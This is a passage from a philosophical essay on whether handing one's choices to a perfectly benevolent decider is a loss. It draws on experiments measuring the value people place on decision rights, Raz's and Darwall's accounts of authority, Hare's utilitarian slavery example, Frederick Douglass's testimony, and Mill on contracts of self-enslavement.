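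On this measure, the right to choose does have some value when the decider would choose worse than she would. A decider that picked at random would get her 5.3 on average, so she would lose 2.7 if she would have picked the best flat herself. But if she finds the best flat only three times in four and otherwise takes the one worth 5, she averages 7.25 and gains 0.75 by handing the choice to a decider that always picks the best. The measure expresses instrumentalism in mathematical form, but it is not an argument for it, because the formula assumes that unchosen options add nothing.

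In 1979 the economist David Kreps explained why people may want a longer menu even though they will take only one thing from it. Suppose that on Monday Ann has to book a restaurant for Friday. One serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. She is equally likely to want fish or steak on Friday, and the dish she wants will be worth 8 to her and the other one 4. The fish restaurant is worth 6 on average and the one that serves both is worth 8, so flexibility is worth 2. In general, if *t* is a taste she might turn out to have and *p*(*t*) is its probability:

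V(A) = the sum, over every *t*, of *p*(*t*) × the highest *u*(x, *t*) of any x in A.

Flexibility loses its value if the decider knows on Monday what Ann will want on Friday. The decider books the fish restaurant when she will want fish and the steak restaurant when she will want steak, so she gets 8 either way. Kreps's formula makes Carter's point about people who cannot predict their own wants more precise. But the formula adds up only the values of results, so it gives Ann no reason to keep a choice instead of giving it to a decider that never errs.

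### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, took the opposite approach and measured freedom without asking how good the options are. They started from three axioms:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- **Strict monotonicity:** a menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
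- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

Together, the axioms imply that only the number of options matters. With four flats, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the menus {*b*} and {*c*} offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice. Adding *a* to both shows that {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} offer equal freedom. Similarly, {*a*} and {*d*} offer equal freedom, and adding *c* to both shows that {*a*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*} do too. So {*a*, *b*} offers as much freedom as {*c*, *d*}, although the two menus have no flat in common, and the same reasoning applies to all pairs. By strict monotonicity, {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*}, and adding *c* to both shows that {*a*, *b*, *c*} offers more than {*a*, *c*}. Any menu of three therefore offers more freedom than any menu of two, and the argument extends to longer menus.

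Sen objected that this makes a choice among three dreadful options as free as a choice among three wonderful ones. He thought a person's freedom depends partly on whether she has reason to value her options. If he is right, the first axiom is false, because someone whose only option is good has more freedom than someone whose only option is terrible. Gustafsson's argument that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value relies on a condition similar to that axiom, so Sen's objection also suggests a way to resist it.

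A compromise rule ranks menus by their best option and counts options only to break ties. By that rule, the menu of flats worth 5, 8 and 3 beats a menu with only the flat worth 8, so Ann loses something when the decider merely matches her choice. But a single flat worth 8.01 beats all three, so the slightest improvement makes up for losing any number of options. Anyone who thinks Ann would need a substantial gain to give up choosing her career needs a way to weigh freedom against results, and these rules don't provide a believable one.

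*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries to see how ordinary people make the comparison. Participants compared menus of hospitals available to two otherwise identical people. For each of 15 pairs of menus, they said which offered more freedom, which had the best hospital and which was better overall. More than 80% of them at least once judged the menu with more freedom to be better overall when its best hospital was no better than the other menu's, and sometimes when it was worse. They did so in 48% of such cases. Most ranked freedom by counting options, much as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require, but relied more on quality to decide which menu was better overall.

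The 48% is more informative than the 80%, since participants needed only one such answer to count towards the 80%. It suggests that many people give freedom some weight, but not always enough to determine their answer. But the participants were judging on behalf of others. In a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, people valued a menu *less* than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly from it. Neither study tested whether it matters who chooses.

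### The delegation game

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a game to measure the control premium directly. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can give that right to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and chooses an effort level of up to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that player pays for the effort.

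In one round, success earned the principal 220 points in the version she preferred and 190 in the version the agent preferred. Failure earned her 100. An effort of *E* cost 0.01 × *E*² points.

If the principal could only say yes or no to delegation, a refusal might just mean that she expected the agent to be lazy. So she states the minimum effort she requires from him. If the effort he has privately chosen meets her minimum, he gets the project, and otherwise she keeps it. Whatever she expects the agent to do, her best strategy is to state the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over. If she set a lower minimum, she might hand it to an agent whose effort leaves her worse off, and if she set a higher one, she might keep it when she would have done better to delegate.

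Suppose a principal cares only about her average earnings. If she runs the project herself, her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points. After that cost, she has a 60% chance of ending up with 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, for an average of 136. If an agent runs it, choosing an effort of 40 and his own preferred version, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. She should therefore be willing to delegate if the agent's effort is at least 40. If she instead requires an effort of 60, she gives up the decision only when delegating earns her an average of at least 154 points, 18 more than she would earn by keeping it.

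Real principals may dislike risk or care what the agent earns, so their average earnings are not a reliable guide to what they want. Bartling, Fehr and Herz therefore turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, without telling her where the lotteries came from. The control lottery had the odds and payoffs she would have faced if she had kept the project. The delegation lottery had those she would have faced with an agent who just met her minimum. She stated her certainty equivalent (CE) for each lottery, meaning the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of it. Since she had been indifferent between keeping the project and delegating it at that minimum:

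CE(control lottery) + value of the decision right = CE(delegation lottery).

If the right had no value in itself, the two certainty equivalents would be the same. Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average, and that most principals put a positive value on the right. The premium rose with the stakes, so it was not just a small fixed amount for the pleasure of being in charge. It also rose as the principal's and agent's interests became more aligned.

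The finding about alignment is the most relevant to Ann. If principals kept control only because they distrusted agents whose interests differed from their own, the premium should have shrunk as those interests converged. But an agent who happens to want the same project is not trying to do what is good for the principal, so even the most closely aligned agents were far from perfectly benevolent.

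The number also depends on principals working out the best minimum. A principal who would put in an effort of 60 herself might demand 60 from the agent because it seems fair, or because it is the first number that comes to mind. The method would count this as value she places on the decision right.

*The Control Premium* (2014), by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, used a simpler task. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of each person's chances, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves about 56% of the time, but they did so about 65% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8–15% of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control. Some of this may be the pleasure of being paid for one's own right answer, which is not quite the same as valuing the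 choice of whom to bet on.

### Independence, power or self-reliance

A principal may keep a decision because she doesn't want another person's decision to affect her, because she enjoys having power over someone else's earnings, or because she wants to carry out her own decision. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, call these motives independence, power and self-reliance. To separate the motives, they ran the delegation game in France and Japan with three kinds of delegate. The table gives the average control premium in points, calculated from their estimates.

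| Who decides if the principal delegates | Motives that could explain a premium | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A computer program, on behalf of a passive participant | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A computer program, with no other participant | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

If people paid for independence, the premium should be higher when another participant would decide for them than when a program would. But it was slightly lower in France and 12 points lower in Japan. If they paid for power, the premium should fall when they can't affect another participant's earnings. It fell by 6 points in France but rose by 9 in Japan. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level. Self-reliance was the only motive with a clear effect in either country.

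These motives roughly match some of the philosophical explanations of Ann's loss. Domination in Pettit's sense requires another agent, and inferiority in Kolodny's sense requires another person who ranks above her. A premium that remains when the delegate is a simple program looks more like a desire to run one's own life.

The match is loose, though, because a stranger who makes one anonymous choice in a laboratory has no lasting power over anybody, so players have little reason to worry about domination or rank. The comparisons also involved only about 40 to 60 principals per group in each country, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. In a different experiment, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that people did value independence.

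### Paying to choose between equally good options

We can best isolate Ann's loss when the decider's choice is exactly as good for her as her own. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) came close to reproducing this case in *Choosing (not) to choose*. They first looked for two lotteries that each participant liked equally. One offered a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The other offered a 50% chance of 600 and a 50% chance of a larger prize, which a computer adjusted over ten rounds to estimate the amount that would make the participant like both lotteries equally.

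Participants then decided whether to choose between their two lotteries themselves or let an anonymous participant choose for them. The price of choosing for themselves varied from round to round, and in some rounds they received a bonus for it instead. Someone who cared only about the lotteries would never pay to keep the choice or turn down a bonus for it.

Among 1,422 people online, the average participant would pay 67 points to choose, about 5% of what the lotteries were worth. But the average conceals a wide disagreement:

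| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | None |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Results from this design are harder to explain away than those from the delegation game, because participants don't have to work out a minimum effort or guess how hard an agent will work. Kreps's preference for flexibility doesn't explain them well either, because participants had no time limit and anyone who was undecided could think for longer without paying. The people who kept the choice also split almost evenly between the two lotteries (49.3% to 50.7%), as one would expect if they were indifferent.

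Distrust does not seem to explain the payments, since people who said they trusted others were no less willing to pay. But Freundt and colleagues concede that some participants may dislike randomness. If they saw the stranger's choice as random, they may have been paying to avoid chance rather than to keep their autonomy.

An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2023), reports a test in which an actual coin toss replaced the stranger. The average payment fell from 67 points to 33. Among the participants whose answers were most consistent, it fell to 15, which was not significantly different from zero. People therefore seem to mind more when another person chooses for them than when chance does, which fits the republican idea that depending on someone else's will is a separate ground for complaint.

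The result is hard to reconcile with the one from France and Japan, where replacing a person with a program did not clearly reduce the premium. The difference may come from the tasks, since someone who hands a choice to a coin may feel that she has chosen to gamble, whereas someone who hands a project to a program gives up decisions about how to run it. Because the tasks differ so much, it is too early to say how much of the premium depends on another person being involved.

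### How stable the premium is

Researchers have repeatedly found a premium. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, reran the original delegation game in Cologne and found a premium of 17.0%, almost exactly the original figure. When Freundt, Herz and Kopp repeated their own experiment at higher stakes with students in a Swiss laboratory, the average payment was 43 points, but the median student would pay nothing.

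*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz) found that a preference for choosing was widespread in nine countries but varied greatly between them. Within each country, it was stronger among people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity. A desire theorist would expect this if people who want to run their own lives lose more by handing over a decision. The variation between countries also fits Raz's view that the importance of autonomy depends on how a society organises its members' lives, although countries also differ in many other ways.

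Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter also had pairs of people play the principal together. The pairs discussed each decision in an online chat and had to agree on it. Their average premium was 17.6%, about the same as for individuals. But it was only 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up during the discussions, and 38.7% in the nine pairs where at least one member did.

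Part of the ordinary premium may be a mistake that people correct when they talk a decision through. The pairs that got on well were also more likely to discuss a decision before committing to an answer, and in four of the ten games their premium was not significantly different from zero. But the researchers did not assign pairs to get on well or badly, and nine pairs is a small group. Perhaps people who quarrel over a decision were already more attached to making it. Even so, if the right to decide has a fixed value for each person, it is surprising that the premium was more than four times as high in one group as in the other.

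### When control changes the results

The best-known experiment on control tested whether having it makes people better off, not whether it has value apart from its results. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published a study of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On another floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for them. The staff gave each resident a plant, watered it, and told them which night to see the film. Three weeks later, the residents with more control were happier and more active.

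In a follow-up 18 months after the experiment, Rodin and Langer reported that 7 of the 47 residents with more control had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30%). They later corrected a statistical error and said the difference was only marginally significant. A standard test gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least this large even if control had no effect on survival, so the result is too weak to show that choosing a plant and a film night helps people live longer.

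Even if it did, the finding would not support the intrinsic-harm view, because health and happiness are results. They belong in R, not in *s*, the value to Ann of not being subject to a decider. If a perfectly benevolent decider knew that Ann would be healthier with more control, it would give her more control. The nursing-home study gives fallible institutions a reason to let residents choose. The delegation experiments are designed to measure whatever value a decision right has when the results are equal.

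### From a price to a harm

If most people will pay to make a choice that cannot improve the result, the payment might be a measure of *s*, depending on what makes a life go well. On that reading, *s* would be about 5% of what was at stake for the average person in the online experiment, and handing over the choice would harm her overall unless the decider improved the result by more than that.

On a desire theory, the payments are good evidence because they show how much people want to choose. They imply that losing the choice harms most people slightly and benefits the 27% who would pay to be rid of it. The experiments therefore count against both the claim that giving up a decision is always harmful and the claim that it never is. Some desire theories count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. On those theories, it matters a great deal whether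 people would still pay the premium after a good discussion.

A hedonist would want to know whether participants felt worse after someone else chose for them. A willingness to pay does not settle this, because on the hedonist's view people can pay for things that do not benefit them, such as lucky charms. The payments may also come from a habit formed under bad deciders, which is how instrumentalists explain the preference for Sen's market. The finding about trust counts somewhat against this explanation, but a habit can outlast the beliefs that produced it.

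The experiments can neither refute nor confirm an objective-list version of the intrinsic-harm view. If self-rule is on the list, its value does not depend on whether anyone will pay for it, so the people who paid to avoid choosing could be giving up something good. And people could want self-rule very much even if it is not on the list.

The payment is also a net figure. Someone who enjoys choosing but dreads regret may be willing to pay nothing, even though delegating would take away the enjoyment and spare her the regret. As Freundt, Herz and Kopp point out, people's behavior shows only the difference in value between choosing and delegating. A payment of 67 points may therefore reflect the appeal of choosing, a dislike of having a stranger choose, or both. The two motives correspond to different accounts of what Ann loses, since she could lose a good that comes from making her own choices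 or suffer an evil that comes from being under someone else's power.

Another limitation is that the stakes were small. Online participants earned an average bonus of about £2 from their choices, and each handed over a single decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that the premium rose with the stakes, but only within the range of payments a laboratory can afford. Nobody can safely infer from it what the right to choose one's own career or spouse is worth, and Scanlon's reasons for making such choices oneself hardly apply to a pair of unfamiliar lotteries that the participant will never see again.

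These experiments also don't test the variant in which Ann's decider only stands by, because in all of them the delegate makes a choice. A closer test would let participants choose for themselves, tell them truthfully that a stranger could have overruled them but was certain not to, and ask how much they would pay to remove the stranger's power. Participants who would pay something would be objecting to the power itself, as Pettit does. If they would pay nothing, that would suggest that they want to make the choice themselves and don't mind a power that nobody uses.

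## Authority justified by results: the case that nothing is lost

Instrumentalists think that a clear-headed person in Ann's position would sacrifice nothing to keep making her own decisions. If her work, health and friendships will be just as good whoever decides, she loses only the role of decider, and instrumentalists do not see how that role benefits her. They regard a decision as a tool, like a map that a traveller can leave at home without loss if her guide knows every path.

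### Rule by the wise

An early version of this view appears in the ninth book of Plato's *Republic*. Socrates pictures the soul as a man, a lion and a many-headed beast, which stand for reason, spirit and appetite. In a just person the man is in charge, and he manages the beast as a farmer tends his crops and keeps down the weeds. In some people reason is naturally too weak to do this and can only flatter the beast. Socrates says that such a person should, for his own good, be the slave of someone whose reason rules. He holds that everyone is better off governed by something wise, "preferably indwelling and his own", but otherwise imposed from outside.

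The argument works best for people who have already lost rational control of their lives. If drinking controls most of a man's decisions, a friend who takes charge of his money removes little self-rule, because he had little to begin with. Ann, by contrast, governs herself fairly well by her own reason, though she makes some mistakes that the decider would not.

The word "preferably" is also awkward for an instrumentalist, because if wisdom from outside were just as good as one's own, there would be no reason to prefer one's own. An instrumentalist can answer that a person's own reason is always available to her, while a wise ruler may die or move away, but this does not apply to a decider that never leaves. Plato adds that people will be alike and friendly if the same wisdom guides them all. This might be a reason to give everyone in Ann's town the same decider, but it does not explain why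 inner rule would be better. His claim that rule by another's wisdom is better than rule by one's own appetites is plausible, and someone who holds the intrinsic-harm view can accept it.

### Authority as a service

A person's wisdom does not by itself give others a duty to obey. A stranger on a train may know exactly how Ann should invest her savings, but she has no duty to follow his orders. Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is meant to explain when a person does have such a duty. The problem, as Raz describes it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), is what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, David Owens sums up Raz's solution as the claim that you should let another person decide for you if that makes you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway.

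Raz calls the main test the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting his directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. She accepts a directive as binding when she lets it replace her own assessment of the reasons it covers.

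Suppose Ann faces 100 medical choices. She would get 70 right by herself, and the decider would get all 100 right. She should treat its directives as binding and let them replace her own assessment, because she will then get every choice right. If she treats them as opinions to weigh against her own, she will sometimes overrule the decider, and she will be wrong every time she does.

*Against Deference to Authority* argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which a person can break when necessary, is likely to lead to better outcomes than complete deference. This is a good objection when an authority sometimes gives foolish orders, but Ann's decider never does, so she would gain nothing from making exceptions.

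Robert Paul Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, because an autonomous person has to judge for herself what to do. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) compares this claim with Raz's account, which suggests an answer. Ann can judge for herself that she will act better by following the decider, much as she judges that a dictionary is more reliable than she is about spelling. But if she makes that judgment once and then obeys for forty years, she has used very little judgment in running her life.

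A perfect decider fails Raz's test in several versions of the story. The thesis requires Ann to act *better* by obeying, so the decider has no authority over choices that she would reliably make just as well herself. The thesis also covers all the reasons that apply to her, including those unrelated to her own good. Suppose she has promised to spend the winter nursing her sister. A decider that aims only at Ann's good might tell her to stay at home and rest, and she would act worse by obeying.

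Raz also thinks that someone exercises authority only if he appeals to people to comply. When the decider cancels Ann's contract for the night job, it asks nothing of her, so it is using power, not authority. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that the subject must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. A decider Ann has never heard of therefore has no authority over her, however well it chooses.

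The test is easiest to pass when Ann knows about the decider, would often choose worse without it, and follows its instructions. Even then, passing the test shows only that she has good reason to obey, and obeying could still be a *pro tanto* harm. Instrumentalists must also claim that she loses nothing by obeying.

### Matters better left to oneself

Raz does not make that further claim. His second requirement, the independence condition, limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Placani illustrates it with a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys can easily leave the rule to the board. If deciding the matter were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over it. Ann's choice of an antibiotic is like the water toys case, but her choice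 of a husband probably isn't.

If we treat the two requirements as a simple sum, we can state them in the notation used earlier for single choices, with *g* for the improvement in results and *s* for the value to Ann of choosing:

- the normal justification thesis requires that *g* > 0;
- the independence condition requires that *g* > *s*.

If *s* were zero for every choice, the two requirements would be the same, and the independence condition would exclude nothing. So the condition has a purpose only if deciding for oneself is sometimes worth something.

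An instrumentalist can say that the value of deciding for oneself lies in its effects, such as the practice a young person gets from managing her own money. The condition then does not apply to the strict version of Ann's story, in which her judgment stays sharp whatever happens. But Raz has more than practice in mind, since he thinks autonomy is part of well-being in societies like Ann's. The condition is therefore compatible with the intrinsic-harm view, though it does not prove it. This is true even where the decider has authority, since Ann may do well to obey it about the antibiotic and still lose something by not deciding.

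Placani doubts that people can always make this comparison. The value of acting well and the value of deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Ann may know that the decider would pick a better career for her but not know whether the improvement matters more than choosing for herself. Then she could not tell whether the decider has authority over her career.

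### Good guidance and the standing to command

Stephen Darwall objects that no one gains authority over a person just because obeying would improve her choices. McBride reports Darwall's example of saving for retirement. Darwall has good reasons to save, and he might do best to follow a financial expert's directives. But the expert has no right to his obedience, so she can't order him to invest, though he may be foolish to ignore her.

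In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For comparison, if someone offers Ann £1,000 to believe that it will rain tomorrow, she has a reason to get herself to believe it, but the money is not evidence of rain. Similarly, the benefits of treating the decider as an authority are a reason to treat it as one, but they do not show that it is one. Himma puts a similar objection in the title of an article, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*.

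Raz agrees that the expert has no authority to command, but denies that she passes his test. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, and he believes her because she is an expert, he knows as much about that question as she does. He can then act on what he knows and doesn't need to obey her. Traffic rules are different because there may be no fact about which side of the road is safer until a legislature creates one by getting everybody to drive on the same side.

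This reply protects Raz's thesis but leaves Ann's decider with much less authority, because most of what the decider offers is knowledge. Once it has told her that the night job would damage her heart, and she believes it, the reply implies that the decider is only an adviser on that question and has no right to her obedience. The decider could still have authority where its decision itself changes what she has reason to do, as when it coordinates her plans with other people's.

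Darwall's objection concerns whether Ann owes anyone obedience, and it does not show that she would be worse off if she obeyed. He allows that putting himself in the expert's hands could be sensible. An instrumentalist can therefore accept that the decider may have no right to rule Ann and still maintain that she loses nothing by doing as it suggests.

### Hare's two islands

Utilitarianism judges institutions by how well they serve everyone's interests. Critics often object that it would therefore have to approve of slavery if slavery produced the most good. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare defended the results-based view even in this hardest case, describing in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) circumstances in which it would be right not to abolish slavery.

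*Slaves and Citizens* (1985), a reply to Hare, summarises his example of the imaginary island of Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel or unusual punishments. The people of nearby Camaica are free but so poor that they regularly ask to become slaves in Juba. Hare thinks such a place is conceivable but very unlikely, because real masters would probably not treat their slaves humanely, and owning people would gradually corrupt the masters' consciences.

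For Hare, then, slavery is wrong because of what it does to people. He accepted that this leaves his theory "exposed to the facts", in a passage quoted in natcphd's forum post *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (2013). A utilitarian cannot rule out slavery in advance and has to show from history that it produces misery.

Hare explains why Juba still seems wrong by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people follow rough general principles from their upbringing because they have to act quickly and with limited knowledge. At the critical level, they ask which principles deserve to guide them. According to a London Review of Books review of *Moral Thinking*, Hare criticised "intuitionists" for treating the everyday principles as the basis of morality, when people can justify or reject them only at the critical level. A firm hatred of slavery is an excellent everyday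 principle, because anyone who made exceptions for kind masters would make many terrible mistakes. But its usefulness in the real world does not make it a good guide for judging an imaginary island.

Hare also imagined an "archangel", a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, which would need only critical thinking. Ann's decider is much like an archangel that decides for only one person. By Hare's reasoning, we can learn little about it from people's everyday distrust of rulers.

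Juba is a poor test of whether Ann loses anything, because the results on the two islands are so different. A Camaican who asks to become a slave is choosing food over hunger, and he can make that choice while hating what he gives up. A better test would make Camaica as prosperous as Juba and then see whether anyone still asked to become a slave. Sen's example of freed workers, who mostly refused well-paid gang labour, suggests the opposite of Hare's story, though it is not a clean test either.

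On Hare's own theory, Ann may also lose something. At the critical level he weighs people's preferences, and many people prefer to run their own lives. If Ann does, that preference is weighed with her others, and frustrating it makes the outcome worse for her. Hare's argument is stronger against an absolute right to freedom than against the view that self-rule is good for those who want it.

### Arneson on the right to a say

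Instrumentalists make a similar argument about voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evaluating democracy by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, from evaluating it by qualities of the method itself, such as fairness. Richard Arneson evaluates it only by its outcomes. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, he agrees that a legitimate government today must, with qualifications, be democratic, but his reason is that democracy produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative.

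Arneson's *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004) opens with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge awards a child to the servant who raised him instead of the mother who left him behind. Arneson likewise thinks political power should go to whoever would use it with the best results. This standard would justify giving power to a perfect ruler if one were available, but since none is, it favours democracy in practice.

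The argument is persuasive about votes, because a vote is a small share of power over other people. If Ann votes for a tax, her neighbours have to pay it, so they can reasonably ask what good it does for her to have a vote. Her choice of a flat or a husband gives her no comparable power over anyone. Someone can agree with Arneson that nobody has a basic right to rule others and still think people have a right to rule themselves, or at least an interest in doing so. To extend his conclusion to personal choices like Ann's, an instrumentalist has to show that power over one's own life needs the same justification as power over someone else's.

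### The case against trusting intuitions

Hare's point about upbringing suggests a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from:

1. Nobody has ever lived under a decider known to be perfectly benevolent.
2. People's intuitions about kind masters and rulers come from experience of real ones, whose power is dangerous even when they are kind.
3. So people would feel that Ann had lost something whether or not she had.
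4. A feeling that people would have either way is not evidence.
5. So the intuition that Ann has lost something is not evidence that she has.

This is the best instrumentalist argument because it explains why so many people would disagree with instrumentalism even if it were true. It also applies to opponents' cases, such as the kindly master and Sen's dictator. In a passage on abortion that Stafforini reproduces, Hare drew the general conclusion that, since our intuitions come from our upbringing, it is futile to appeal to them and we should ask what they ought to be.

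One weakness of this argument is that it also undermines the opposite intuition. If nobody has experience of perfect deciders, a reader who feels sure that Ann has lost nothing is no better placed to judge than one who feels sure she has lost something. An instrumentalist then needs another reason, such as the simplicity of a theory that doesn't count self-rule as good in itself. Simplicity gives the view some support, but hedonism is simpler still, and many instrumentalists reject it.

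The second premise is also a psychological claim that could be false. If the intuition came entirely from distrust of real rulers, it should fade in people with long experience of someone reliable. A patient whose doctor has been right for twenty years should not mind if the doctor stops asking for her consent. If she still minds, distrust is not the whole explanation, although she may be following a habit she learned with worse doctors.

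Harman (2015), in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics*, defends arguments from imaginary cases against the complaint that people disagree about them. She points out that the premise of such an argument is a claim about the case, not a claim that everyone accepts it. Someone who argues that Ann has lost something is also making a claim about Ann's life, so a survey of opinions would not refute it. But the debunker can accept this and ask what reason we have to believe the claim if we would have the feeling behind it even if Ann had lost nothing.

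In *Types of Intuition*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel sympathises with W. D. Ross, who thought that giving up what we see to be right because a theory requires it would be like giving up our experience of beauty. But Nagel thinks some theory is unavoidable because people's moral views conflict so deeply. He describes John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. By that method, the intuition about Ann counts, but less than a judgment about a familiar case.

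### Frederick Douglass on good masters

Frederick Douglass, who said in his 1850 lecture *The Nature of Slavery* that he had spent more than twenty years in slavery, had lived under both cruel and milder masters. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he recalls his boyhood in Baltimore, where he had enough food and clothing and a mistress who had begun to teach him to read. He was miserable there, and writes, "It was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated." He says that being well fed and clothed could not make up for the loss of his liberty.

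Frederick Douglass planned an escape while working for William Freeland, a farmer he considered the best master he ever had. He concluded that a slave with a bad master wants a good one and, once he has a good one, wants to be his own master. By his account, decent treatment made him want freedom more because he was no longer too hungry and exhausted to think about it.

Douglass's testimony is strong evidence against the idea that people object to masters only because masters mistreat them. He had thought about the distinction between slavery and its cruelties, and having been enslaved, he had better grounds for drawing it than any philosopher working from an invented case. On a desire theory of well-being, his testimony also strongly supports the claim that slavery harmed him apart from the beatings, since he described what he wanted and did not have.

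Frederick Douglass's account of his enslavement cannot show what he would have lost under a perfectly benevolent decider, because he never had one. Freeland only hired him, and his owner, Thomas Auld, could have sold him at any time. Other people took his wages. His mistress in Baltimore stopped teaching him to read when her husband objected, and Douglass writes that he felt cheated because slaveholders tried to keep him ignorant. These things were part of slavery itself, so his hatred of slavery need not have been only a hatred of having someone else make his decisions.

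A utilitarian like Hare can also count Douglass's misery as an effect of slavery, one that would make even a comfortable plantation worse. That explanation does not apply to Ann if she never finds out about her decider, but Douglass's testimony does not cover that case either, because he knew what he lacked. He also never agreed to his condition, whereas Ann, in most versions of her story, chose to hand over her decisions.

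## Consent: giving one's decisions away, and being able to take them back

In most versions of her story, Ann agreed to have a decider, and her consent affects whether the arrangement wrongs her. A surgeon who takes a kidney from an unwilling patient commits a grave assault. If the patient is a willing donor, the surgeon does nothing wrong, but the donor still loses a kidney. Ann's consent could likewise mean that nobody has wronged her, even if she has lost something.

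How far consent removes the harm of giving up decisions depends on what the person would otherwise lose. She can waive a right to decide, and on Gerald Dworkin's definition, a decider that overrules her with her consent is not paternalistic. If her well-being consists in getting what she wants, then wanting the arrangement may remove the loss. If self-rule is good for her whether or not she wants it, the loss remains. Consent also does little to reduce domination, which depends on what the decider can do to her now, whatever she agreed to in the past.

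### Delegating, binding oneself and giving up for good

Ann can hand over a decision on different terms. She delegates a task if she asks the decider to pick an antibiotic but stays free to pick one herself. She binds herself if she gives up control for a time on terms she sets, like Simpson's drinker, who has to wait a day for the key to his alcohol cabinet. She alienates her power to decide if she transfers it permanently, so that she can't take it back even if she changes her mind.

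| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task | One matter | Until the task is finished | At any time |
| Binding oneself | Matters that the person names | A period or condition that she sets | After notice, or when the period or condition ends |
| Alienating the power to decide | Up to her whole life | Permanent | None |

Ann loses little by delegating, even if self-rule is good in itself. She leaves the antibiotic to someone else's judgment but uses her own to decide what deserves her attention. The drinker gives up more, because for a day he cannot have what he wants, but he gains better control over how he spends the year.

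Few people worry about permanence alone. Someone who sells a house can never again choose the colour of its front door, but she controls her life as much as before. A soldier who enlists for four years gives up far more control, but he gets it back. Philosophers have argued mostly about agreements that give away a wide range of decisions permanently, with no way out, and their usual example is a contract to become a slave.

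### Mill and Nozick on selling oneself

Mill discusses such a contract in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He normally opposes interfering with choices that affect only the chooser, but he thinks the law is right to refuse to enforce this one:

1. The reason for leaving people's voluntary choices alone is respect for their liberty.
2. A person who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act.
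3. Enforcing the sale would therefore defeat the purpose of leaving him free to choose.
4. So respect for liberty is no reason to enforce it.

Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require a person to be "free not to be free". He adds that turning up for work every morning is a sign that a person finds the job at least bearable only if he is free to leave, which a slave is not. This second point hardly matters for Ann, whose decider knows how she is doing. The numbered argument does not depend on bad results, so it applies to her in full.

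Critics object that Mill's argument would also rule out choices that liberals allow. A patient who refuses a life-saving transfusion gives up every later choice, yet few liberals would force the blood on her. Mill can reply that his conclusion is about enforcement. The patient asks nobody to hold her to her refusal, and she can change her mind while she is conscious, whereas a master wants the law's help against a slave who has changed his mind. This reply answers the transfusion case, but it extends the argument to many ordinary agreements, which the law also enforces against people who change their minds. Mill accepts part of this extension. He says that life constantly requires people to limit their freedom, but he doubts that any agreement, except one about money or what money can buy, should leave people no liberty at all to withdraw.

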